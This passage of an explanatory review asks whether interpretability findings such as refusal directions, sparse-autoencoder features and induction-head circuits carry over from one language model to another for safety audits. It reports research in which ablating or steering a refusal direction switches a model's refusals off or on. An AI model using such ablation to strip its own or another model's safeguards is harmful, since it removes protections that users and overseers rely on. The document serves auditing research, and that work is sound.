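# Can interpretability findings from one AI model be reused to audit another?

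## What would it mean for an interpretability finding to transfer?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. A large language model is a neural network with billions of numerical parameters, which a training process adjusts automatically until the network predicts text well. Its developers therefore know how they trained it but not how it arrives at a given answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to trace a model's behaviour to causes among its internal parts.

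An auditor who uses interpretability to look inside a model might catch something that tests of its outputs miss, such as a tendency to deceive that shows only under rare conditions. But the work is slow, researchers have done most of it on models whose parameters are public, and many of the models that most need an audit are closed. It would help a great deal if a finding about one model's internals held for another. Whether a finding transfers depends partly on what "transfer" means, because people use the word for claims of very different strength.

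### How a transformer computes

Most chat assistants run on a transformer, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. At each layer two components read these vectors and add something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

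hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, Attn is what the attention component adds, and h′ₗ is the vector after that addition. MLP is what the multi-layer perceptron then adds, using h′ₗ as its input. The equation leaves out some rescaling. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The model uses the final total to compute a probability for each possible next token.

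Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head assigns weights to tokens elsewhere in the text and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current token. The MLP processes each position separately. It maps the vector at that position to a larger set of units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function and writes the result back. Roughly speaking, MLPs transform the information that attention moves, and they also retrieve facts.

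### A running example: the direction that makes a model refuse

A single neuron usually doesn't correspond to a single concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers now more often look for features, which are properties of the input or output that the model represents. They expect to find many features as directions. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), and the activations shift along it when the property is present. This is a working approximation with known exceptions. For example, researchers have found that some models represent the days of the week in a circle.

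Refusal is a good example, because the finding is simple and other researchers have since tried to move it between models. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

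r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They did this at every layer and at each template token after the user's instruction, which gave many candidate vectors per model. They then tested the candidates on 32 more prompts of each kind and chose the one whose removal suppressed refusal the most. They considered only vectors that came from the first 80% of the layers, produced refusal when added, and barely changed the model's behavior on harmless prompts when removed.

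Researchers test such a vector by intervening on it. Steering adds the vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Ablation removes each activation's component along the vector, replacing x with x − r̂(r̂ · x), where r̂ is the vector scaled to length one. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions without intervention, and far fewer after ablation. Steering made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

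A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, here the harmfulness of a prompt, from the model's activations. A working probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that the direction their probe used detected harm well but did not control refusal when they amplified it.

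The difference of averages and the probe both require the researcher to choose a concept first, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations. It is a second, small network that learns to approximate each activation vector h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where D holds the dictionary's directions and z is a list of their strengths, nearly all zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries. A person or another model then labels each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most.

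A circuit is a claim about how a model computes, whereas features describe what it represents. The claim is that a set of connected components together performs an identifiable task. Arditi and colleagues took a first step towards identifying a circuit for refusal. In Qwen 1.8B, they found the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction, and saw that these heads normally attend to the user's instruction in the prompt.

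Researchers disagree about how much this example establishes. Arditi and colleagues say that the meaning of the direction is unclear, and that it might represent "harm" or "danger". *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two later results. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each mediate refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for lack of ability, and reports a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them has much the same effect. So "the refusal direction" is best read as "a direction that suffices to control refusal", and we can still ask whether such a direction transfers.

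### What an audit does with such a finding

An audit of a model's internals has five steps. The auditor chooses a concern, finds the part of the model that does the relevant computation, works out what that part represents, intervenes on it to see whether behaviour changes as that interpretation predicts, and reports the result. The middle three correspond closely to the steps of reverse engineering that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls decomposition, description and validation. When validation fails, the investigator tries another decomposition or description.

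Suppose an auditor is concerned that a model refuses by reacting to alarming words and would miss a harmful request in mild language. The auditor trains harm probes at many places in the model and finds one where they do well, but the probe there could still be detecting alarming words rather than harm. To separate the two, Bosco and Srinivasan wrote harmful and benign prompts that matched in wording and sentence structure. On these prompts, a classifier given only surface properties ranked a harmful prompt above a benign one 54% of the time, where chance is 50%, while the probe on the model's activations did so 99% of the time. This supports the interpretation that the probe detects harm. To test whether the probe's direction affects the model's behavior, the auditor then ablates it and compares the effect with that of ablating a random direction of equal size. The report should name the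 exact model, layers, prompts and controls so that readers can judge how widely the result applies.

Localising, interpreting and intervening require white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations. An auditor with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. Black-box tests are fast and require few resources, but they cover a finite set of inputs, and Barez and colleagues note that they can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

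How an auditor can reuse a finding depends on whether they have white-box or black-box access to the target model. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transfer directions between models. They point out that their technique needs the target's activations, and that anyone who has those can also look for the direction in the target directly. An old finding can therefore at most save labour for an auditor with white-box access. An auditor with black-box access can use it only to form a hypothesis about the closed model, and can't check that hypothesis by examining the model's internals.

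### Five things "transfer" could mean

The source is the model in which researchers made a finding, and the target is the model to which someone wants to apply it. A claim that the finding transfers could mean any of the following, from least to most ambitious.

1. Method: the procedure that gave the finding in the source gives a working result in the target.
2. Function: the target contains something that does the same job.
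3. Locus: that something sits at a corresponding place, for instance at the same relative depth (the layer's number divided by the number of layers).
4. Direction: the source's own vector does its job in the target, once a learned map has translated it.
5. Wiring: the same arrangement of components, connected in the same way, does the work in both models.

Refusal directions have turned up in 13 models, but the refusal experiments show that this does not settle all five points on this list.

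A method transfers if the vector it produces in the new model passes the causal tests. Producing a vector is not enough, because subtracting one average from another always gives one. In Mistral-7B, the vector barely passes. Armstrong and colleagues found that this model refused only 9% of harmful prompts before steering, and that steering with its own direction produced refusal on at most 20% of harmless ones. They dropped the model as a target. The 13 models of Arditi and colleagues all passed, but by very different margins. Their score for induced refusal is a log-odds, so zero means even odds, and a vector needed only a score above zero to pass. Llama-3 8B scored 7.7 and Llama-3 70B scored 0.13.

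Passing also doesn't guarantee that the vectors have the same function in each model. If harmfulness and refusal are separate directions, as Zhao and colleagues hold, then the same recipe could pick up mostly harmfulness in one model and mostly refusal in another, and the selection rule doesn't prevent this. The chosen token position also varied. It was the last token of the prompt in nine of the models and the fifth from the end in three. An auditor who wanted to know whether a model recognises harm would care whether a vector mostly captured harmfulness or refusal, even though both vectors induce refusal.

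Even when two models share a function, it may be found at different depths. Llama-2 70B and Qwen 72B both have 80 layers, but the best refusal direction came from layer 21 in Llama and layer 62 in Qwen, relative depths of 0.26 and 0.78. In most of the 13 models it came from nearer the middle, and in nine of them from between 0.43 and 0.65. The three largest models were the furthest from the middle, which makes it harder to extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones.

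The best layer for steering a model is not always the only one that works. Armstrong and colleagues tried three depths in newer models, and in some of them several depths worked. But none of the three worked in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B. Llama refused every harmless prompt when steered at depth 0.25 or 0.5, but only 6% at 0.75. Qwen refused none at 0.25 or 0.5 and all of them at 0.75. An auditor who steered this Qwen model at depth 0.5 because that worked in Llama would see no effect, and might wrongly conclude that there was nothing to find.

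Reusing the direction itself requires translating it, because a vector from one model has no meaning in another as it stands. The two activation spaces can differ in their number of dimensions, and even when the numbers match, the axes do not correspond, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains. Researchers usually translate with a linear map M, fitted on both models' activations for the same prompts. A steering direction is a displacement, so it goes forward through the map from source to target. A probe scores activations, so the natural procedure is to map the target's activations back into the source's space and score them there, which is equivalent to multiplying the probe by the transpose of the reverse map.

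Armstrong and colleagues measured success as recovery, the share of the native direction's effect that the carried direction reproduces:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

where E is the rate of refusal that steering induces and E₀ is the rate without it. Across 100 pairs of models, a map that they fitted on ordinary questions gave a recovery of 54%. When they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data, recovery rose to 102%. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems gave 2%. The models, the depths and the native directions were the same in all three cases. So two models can have refusal directions at matching depths while the carried vector does almost nothing, and a failure of this kind may be the fault of the map.

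A successful transfer can also mislead. Bosco and Srinivasan warn that a flexible map could construct the target's own refusal direction from the fitting data, so the transferred vector would work even if the two models had nothing in common. They therefore also used a map that can only rotate the space, not stretch or reshape it. A harm probe from the source separated harmful from harmless prompts in the target perfectly when they fitted the rotation on matching prompts, but did worse than chance when they deliberately mismatched the prompts.

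Their experiment also gives the clearest reason to distinguish a refusal direction from the components that write it. It carried the direction from Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, to Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that passes information along the text through a recurrent state and has no attention. Removing the carried direction made Falcon-Mamba answer harmful prompts about as often as removing its native direction did, while removing a random direction had far less effect. Because Falcon-Mamba has no attention, it cannot write its refusal direction with attention heads like the eight in Qwen 1.8B. An auditor who knew that the direction carries over would still not know which components to inspect.

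The five are ordered more by ambition than by strict logic. For example, the carried direction worked in Qwen2.5-72B, but only because Armstrong and colleagues had already used that model's native direction to find the depth at which to apply it, 0.75. They built the carried vector without labels from the target model, but used such labels to decide where and how strongly to apply it.

### Other ways for two models to correspond

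Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, addresses the same problem by asking what it could mean for two models to have the "same" circuit. It cannot mean having the same head number, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Even when one architecture is trained twice on the same data, there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same thing in both models. Trott proposes five axes along which a claim might generalise.

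The functional axis concerns whether components in each model meet the same functional definition, wherever they are. Trott treats this as the minimal standard. The positional axis concerns absolute position (always layer 3) or relative position (always halfway through the layers). The developmental axis concerns timing, such as whether heads of a certain kind emerge after two billion tokens of training in every model. The relational axis concerns how components interact, as when heads of one kind always sit in the layer just after heads of another kind. The configurational axis concerns geometry, such as whether components with a given function occupy a particular region of weight space.

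Most of these axes have a counterpart in the list above. Function and position match directly, relations are a large part of what wiring means, and a direction that survives a rotation is a configurational correspondence. The developmental axis is new. For refusal, it would mean that the direction forms at a similar stage of training in each model. An outsider can check this only where a developer has released intermediate checkpoints, and most have not. Models can also match more closely on one axis than on another. In Trott's test case, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token formed at consistent points in training, but their positions were much less consistent.

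Trott argues that the axes other than functional identity are not necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing, but that they add confidence, because circuits that also develop similarly and occupy similar positions are more plausibly the same mechanism. The case for these axes could be stronger in an audit, since an auditor needs to know where to look and what to intervene on, and functional identity doesn't provide either.

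A harder problem, Trott argues, is that a claim about "language models" in general needs a representative sample, and nobody has said what that would be. The models available for study exist because of particular research or commercial interests, so the thirteen open chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied can't be treated as a representative sample. Arditi and colleagues themselves caution that their result may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

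### Weak and strong universality

An older conjecture, the universality hypothesis, underlies all of this. It holds that different networks learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. It became prominent in 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues reported that the early layers of many image models contain curve detectors built from analogous circuits. They noted that if the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models one by one.

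In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models that train in similar ways. Weak universality holds that common principles govern the solutions, but each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups and found that the general algorithm recurred while the particular components varied from run to run. They took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

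Barez and colleagues later defined strong and weak universality slightly differently. In their usage, strong universality means that representations converge on a shared form, while weak universality concerns algorithms. A refusal direction that can be transferred between models with only a rotation is evidence for strong universality under this definition. The definition used by Chughtai and colleagues also requires the circuits to match, which they cannot do between Llama and Falcon-Mamba.

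In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues included two questions about transfer in their list of the field's open problems. One was whether methods work on architectures other than those they were developed for, and the other was whether conclusions about one model family hold for another. They observed that nearly all work up to then had studied three broad families, one of image models and two of text models, and so had rarely distinguished what was specific to one model from what was general. Most direct tests of transfer date from 2026 and use open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters.

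## Do different models learn the same features?

Two models can represent the same inputs as similar without having matching features. For example, both might place questions about poisons close together and far from questions about cooking, while the direction that represents "poison" in one model resembles no feature that anyone has found in the other. Whether models arrange inputs in similar ways is therefore a separate question from whether their individual features match. Language models do arrange inputs similarly, although untrained models do too. One-to-one matches between features are harder to find, and researchers miss many of them even when they compare two searches of the same model.

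### Comparing how two models arrange inputs

Because the axes of two models do not correspond, researchers compare the similarities among inputs instead of the activations themselves. They run both models on the same n inputs and put one model's activations in a matrix X, with a row for each input, and the other's in a matrix Y. The table XXᵀ then holds the inner product of every pair of rows, which measures how similar the first model's activations are for those two inputs. YYᵀ does the same for the second model. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, measures how well the two tables agree. After subtracting each column's mean, its linear form is

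CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two tables are proportional, and 0 when no column of X correlates with any column of Y.

The CKA similarity score stays the same if either model's activations are rotated or all scaled by the same factor. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because the order of a network's neurons is arbitrary. They rejected scores that are unchanged by every invertible linear map, because such scores are the same for all activations when the vectors have at least as many entries as there are inputs. CKA correctly matched the layers of image classifiers trained from different random starting parameters. It also showed that early layers, but not later ones, were similar in networks trained on different datasets.

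CKA has two limits for an auditor. A high score doesn't show that individual features match, because rotating a model's activations leaves the score unchanged. The score also depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so a direction that is rarely active, as one for deception might be, has little effect on it. Two models could share such a direction and still have a low CKA.

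### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about arrangement, that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they train on different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as shadows cast by the world. The paper gives three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to reach the best representation if one exists, and training favours simple solutions.

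To test the idea, Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models, using captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image and its caption, they measured what share of the nearest neighbours were the same in the vision model as in the language model. The overlap was greater for better language models, but it reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

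*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later identified two reasons larger models get higher similarity scores without being more alike. CKA rises with the ratio of dimensions in each activation vector to the number of inputs, even when the activations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best pair, so deeper models have more chances at a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling one model's inputs so they no longer matched the other's, repeating the whole search many times, and counting only the amount by which the real score exceeded the shuffled scores.

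They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The neighbour overlap expected by chance is also small, at 10/1,023, or about 0.01, for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

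*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all the inputs with the shortest possible network of links, then counts the links that both networks contain. This measure kept rising with capability after the correction. The trend flattened when the shared links also had to agree in length, and neighbour overlap flattened under the same kind of requirement. The two groups disagree about whether convergence is only local, but both find that distances converge much less than relations do.

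Both experiments compared vision models with language models. Two language models trained on much of the same web text could well agree more closely, but neither experiment measured that. Even if they do, agreement about neighbours would not be enough to transfer a steering vector from one model to the other, because a list of neighbours doesn't determine the vector's direction or length. Whether a linear map can translate the vector would have to be tested separately.

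### Sixteen language models on the same problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 instruction-tuned language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 800 problems that covered mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The main results come from the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models, and they used the two largest to check the effect of scale. For each model, they found the layer at which a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. They called the layers before that point "pre-decision" and the rest "post-decision".

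The average CKA was 0.875 in the pre-decision layers and 0.274 in the post-decision layers. The drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. Usama and Chang conclude that findings about how models process their input should carry over between architectures, while findings about late-layer reasoning probably won't.

That conclusion calls for caution. The same paper reports an average CKA of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the post-decision layers, since those are the later ones. CKA is also a poor guide to any single direction. The refusal direction that Armstrong and colleagues transferred to Qwen2.5-72B worked three quarters of the way through the layers, so late layers can share a direction that matters for safety, regardless of their overall similarity.

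A comparison with untrained models also shows that a high CKA score is not enough to conclude that two models learned the same features. Pairs of models with random parameters scored 0.864, while pairs of trained models scored 0.612. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern, at 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones. Chance would give an overlap of a few percent at most, so the untrained models do arrange the problems alike. Since they have not learned anything, the similarity must come from the text of the problems and the general design of a transformer, which they share before training.

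Shuffling the inputs, as Gröger and colleagues did, would not remove this kind of similarity. Shuffling tests whether two models agree more than they would on unrelated inputs, and two untrained models pass that test. To show that learning produced the agreement, researchers also need to compare untrained models. Usama and Chang report that comparison only for the models overall, not for each stage, so it is unknown how much of the 0.875 is due to learning. They take the lower score of trained models as a sign that training makes models less similar. That may be true of the arrangement as a whole, but trained models could still have features in common, because training could add some features that they share and many that they don't.

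The models were also more similar on hard problems than on easy ones. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved, and the two largest models had a similar gap. If models converged because they had all learned to represent the same reality accurately, they should have been most similar on the problems they solved. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. After seeing the results, Usama and Chang suggested that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways.

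Finally, they tested whether models share information about their own correctness. A probe trained on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly was 66% accurate on other models. Always guessing the more common outcome would have given 62.9%, so the gain is about three percentage points. They also don't describe how they applied a probe to a model whose vectors have a different length.

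They then removed the part of the activations that best predicted correctness. This changed 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved. On a larger set of problems that at least ten models had solved, it changed an average of 5.5% of answers across the eight models they tested, and between 3 and 7% in each. They conclude that the models share this information but make little use of it. The result probably applies more to correctness than to shared features in general, because removing a signal that predicts correctness barely better than a constant guess is unlikely to change much. Removing a refusal direction, by contrast, has a large effect, so an auditor has to test each shared feature separately.

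### Matching features one by one

Neurons are the simplest parts to match across models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues took five GPT-2 models trained with different random seeds, which set their starting parameters, and correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across the models over 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in another model, and most of those had a clear interpretation.

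Single neurons often mix several concepts, so a low figure for neurons doesn't mean the figure for features is also low. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan and colleagues (2024) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from different language models. They paired features whose activations correlated on the same text, then measured how similarly the paired features were arranged in the two models, and found significant similarity. However, this score covers only paired features, so it doesn't measure what share of all features have a good match.

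Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured that share in the easiest case, where both SAEs describe the same model. They trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed. The features in an SAE come in no particular order, so they matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

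Each SAE feature has two vectors, one that detects the feature and one that writes it back into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs twice, once using each kind of vector. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries about four times as large, the figure was 30%.

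The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine trained on the Pythia layer, it was still about 35%. Some of these features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short character sequences inside longer words.

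These figures depend on the type of SAE. An older type, which penalises the total strength of the active features, gives more repeatable results, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% of features in common. The newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active, gives less repeatable results. Larger dictionaries lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, was trained from the same random seed. SAEs from that collection may therefore match each other better than SAEs trained from different seeds.

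Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test with 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they estimated the probability of finding it again as

p̂ = (number of other SAEs that contain a match) / 95

On average, a feature came back in about 75% of the other SAEs, well above the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. One likely reason is that Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder vectors to match, but the two studies also differed in model, layer and dictionary size. About half of the features came back in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 8 to 10% were unstable, coming back in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. It ranged from 0.5 to 4% in Gemma-2 2B to 47% in one setting of Pythia 160M.

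Unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active, and this still harmed predictions far less than removing the stable ones. The labels for unstable features were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features.

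This is partly reassuring for an auditor, because an SAE loses little by missing some letter-fragment detectors. But Barez and colleagues note that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific features vary from seed to seed. An auditor looking for a behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions may well need one of the rare features.

### Why similar spaces can have unmatched features

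Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs trained on the same activations. Fewer than half of the features matched, even though the CKA of those activations with themselves is 1.

Suppose that part of a model's activation space has three dimensions. One SAE describes it with features along the axes:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

Another SAE uses these directions instead:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3

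The second set is a rotation of the first, so either set can represent every point in the space exactly, and CKA between the two representations is 1. But the highest cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 2/3 (about 0.67), so no features match at a threshold of 0.7.

SAE training favours sparsity, which should help to select between such sets. If the model really does use one axis at a time, the first set is sparser, so the SAE should learn that one. Barez and colleagues explain that this works in theory when the true features are close to perpendicular. In language models, many features are correlated, and then several sets can be about equally sparse. For example, some models represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single set of directions divides up in an obviously correct way.

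Gerasimov and colleagues checked this explanation on artificial data with known features. They placed 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 spread across it and 20 confined to a plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 spread-out features nearly every time, while the features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The plane's location was still much more consistent across SAEs than chance would predict.

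The SAEs for GPT-2 behaved similarly. The unstable features of one SAE spanned roughly the same space as those of another, even though the individual features differed. So SAEs trained with different seeds often seem to divide the same space differently. But by the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used, that space had the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, so knowing it narrows down a search only slightly. They also caution that their results do not show that every unstable feature arises in this way.

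Features from two models can therefore fail to match because the models represent different things or because their SAEs divided up the same thing differently. Comparing one SAE from each model cannot distinguish between these causes. Training a second SAE on one of the models, with a new seed, shows how many mismatches to expect even when the model is the same.

### What a catalogue from another model can offer

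An auditor with a catalogue of labelled SAE features from an open model can use the labels as a list of concepts to look for in a different model, although the vectors are no use without a map between the two models. Some evidence suggests that such a list would carry over. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs.

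For each construct, such as the for loop, Wilam found the neurons that were active on every prompt containing it. Some of these neurons might respond only to the word "for", so Wilam also ran prompts where the keyword appeared outside its normal role, such as in a comment, and excluded the neurons that responded to the keyword alone. The share that remained shows how much of the activity is specific to the construct. The two models ranked the constructs similarly by this measure, with rank correlations of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. The signal was clearest at different depths in the two models, 12 or 13 layers apart.

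A catalogue from one of these models would therefore have helped an auditor guess, with many errors, which constructs have dedicated neurons in the other model. It would not have helped the auditor locate those neurons. Two code models are also a narrow basis for conclusions about chat models. A programming language's grammar provides a complete list of constructs to test, but no such list exists for concepts like deception.

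A plausible label is not enough reason to trust a catalogue entry. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random parameters, and an automated procedure still produced labels with high scores. However, the random model's features seldom reappeared when the seed changed, which distinguished it from a trained model. A catalogue would therefore be more useful if it recorded how often each feature reappeared. Labels do give some indication of stability, since GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones by their labels alone with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100. Gerasimov and colleagues also built SAEs from the most repeatable features of several runs, and these reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary SAEs. The experiment did not test whether features that survive a change of seed are also more likely to exist in other models, though that is a natural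 guess.

The bigger risk is that the search finds no match. Suppose the auditor takes a feature for flattery from the catalogue and finds no counterpart in an SAE of the target model. By Paulo and Belrose's standard, the same search in Llama 3 8B would fail for 70% of features even if the target were the same model. A failed match is therefore very weak evidence that the target lacks the concept. Crosscoders avoid the matching step by learning a single dictionary for two models, but they have other problems.

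If the auditor already knows which concept to look for and has white-box access, training a probe on the target itself is more direct. Barez and colleagues suggest that such supervised methods may be more reliable than SAEs when the concept is known in advance. One reason is that SAE features can miss cases that their labels cover. For example, a feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word is active instead.

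None of this evidence comes from frontier models. The similarity scores cover language models of up to 72 billion parameters, and the tests of SAE seeds cover models of up to 8 billion. It isn't clear which way the results would change with scale. Paulo and Belrose found the least overlap in their largest model, which also had the largest dictionary, while Gerasimov and colleagues found the fewest unstable features in their largest model.

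## Do different models build the same circuits?

Researchers have found a few simple circuits in nearly every language model they have examined. But small networks can use different circuits to reach the same accuracy on a task, and a single language model can use different circuits for two versions of the same task.

### Induction heads

The best evidence that circuits recur comes from induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. At each token, an attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the current token's query with earlier tokens' keys, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value the head adds at the current position.

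Suppose a text begins "Vera Blom met Sam. Vera" and each word is one token. Two heads in different layers combine to predict "Blom":

1. At "Blom", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and records in the residual stream that this token was "Vera".
2. At the second "Vera", the induction head's query matches the key of any token that came right after a "Vera". The head therefore attends to "Blom" and raises the probability that "Blom" comes next.

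The circuit needs at least two layers because the induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer. The circuit also works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for induction heads in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model a random sequence of tokens and then repeated it, so that memorised phrases couldn't help. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made the model more likely to predict that token. Induction heads formed early in training in models of every size with more than one layer. At the same point, the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Changing the architecture in a way that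 shifted when the heads could form also shifted the timing of this improvement to match.

It is less certain how much induction heads matter in large models. Removing them from small models greatly reduced how much those models benefited from earlier text, but for large models Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence. They also defined induction heads by behaviour, because tracing the circuit through a large model's weights was too complicated. Their results therefore show that the function recurs in models of many sizes, but they confirm the two-step wiring only in small ones. Trott counts this wiring as part of what makes a head an induction head, yet a head in a large model can pass the behavioural test without anyone having checked which earlier head it depends on.

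Trott suggests that these heads can be expected in almost every language model because repeating earlier sequences directly helps with predicting the next token, the task they all train on. The behaviours that most worry auditors, such as deception, have no such direct link to that task.

### Small networks that solve one task in different ways

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from small networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained to combine elements of mathematical groups. A group is a set with a suitable rule for combining any two of its elements. The hours on a clock are one example, with 8 + 10 = 6 because the count restarts after 12. The 120 ways of reordering five objects are another, since doing two reorderings in a row gives another reordering.

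The networks turn each element a into a matrix ρ(a), multiply the matrices for the two inputs, and compare the product with every possible answer c:

score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. For the right answer, the three matrices multiply to give the identity matrix, which produces the highest possible score.

A group has several sets of matrices that can play this role, called irreducible representations, and each has its own circuit. The group of reorderings has six, not counting a trivial one. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two of the six, which explained 84.8% of the variance in its output scores. Removing the rest of the variance did not hurt its performance. Networks trained with other random seeds differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what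 order. A circuit that matters in one network can therefore be missing from an equally accurate one.

Models can also learn different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers on addition that wraps around, as on a clock, and found two algorithms. Both start by placing each number a on a circle at the point (cos ωa, sin ωa), where ω is the angle between consecutive numbers. On a 12-hour clock, ω is 30°.

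The clock algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb

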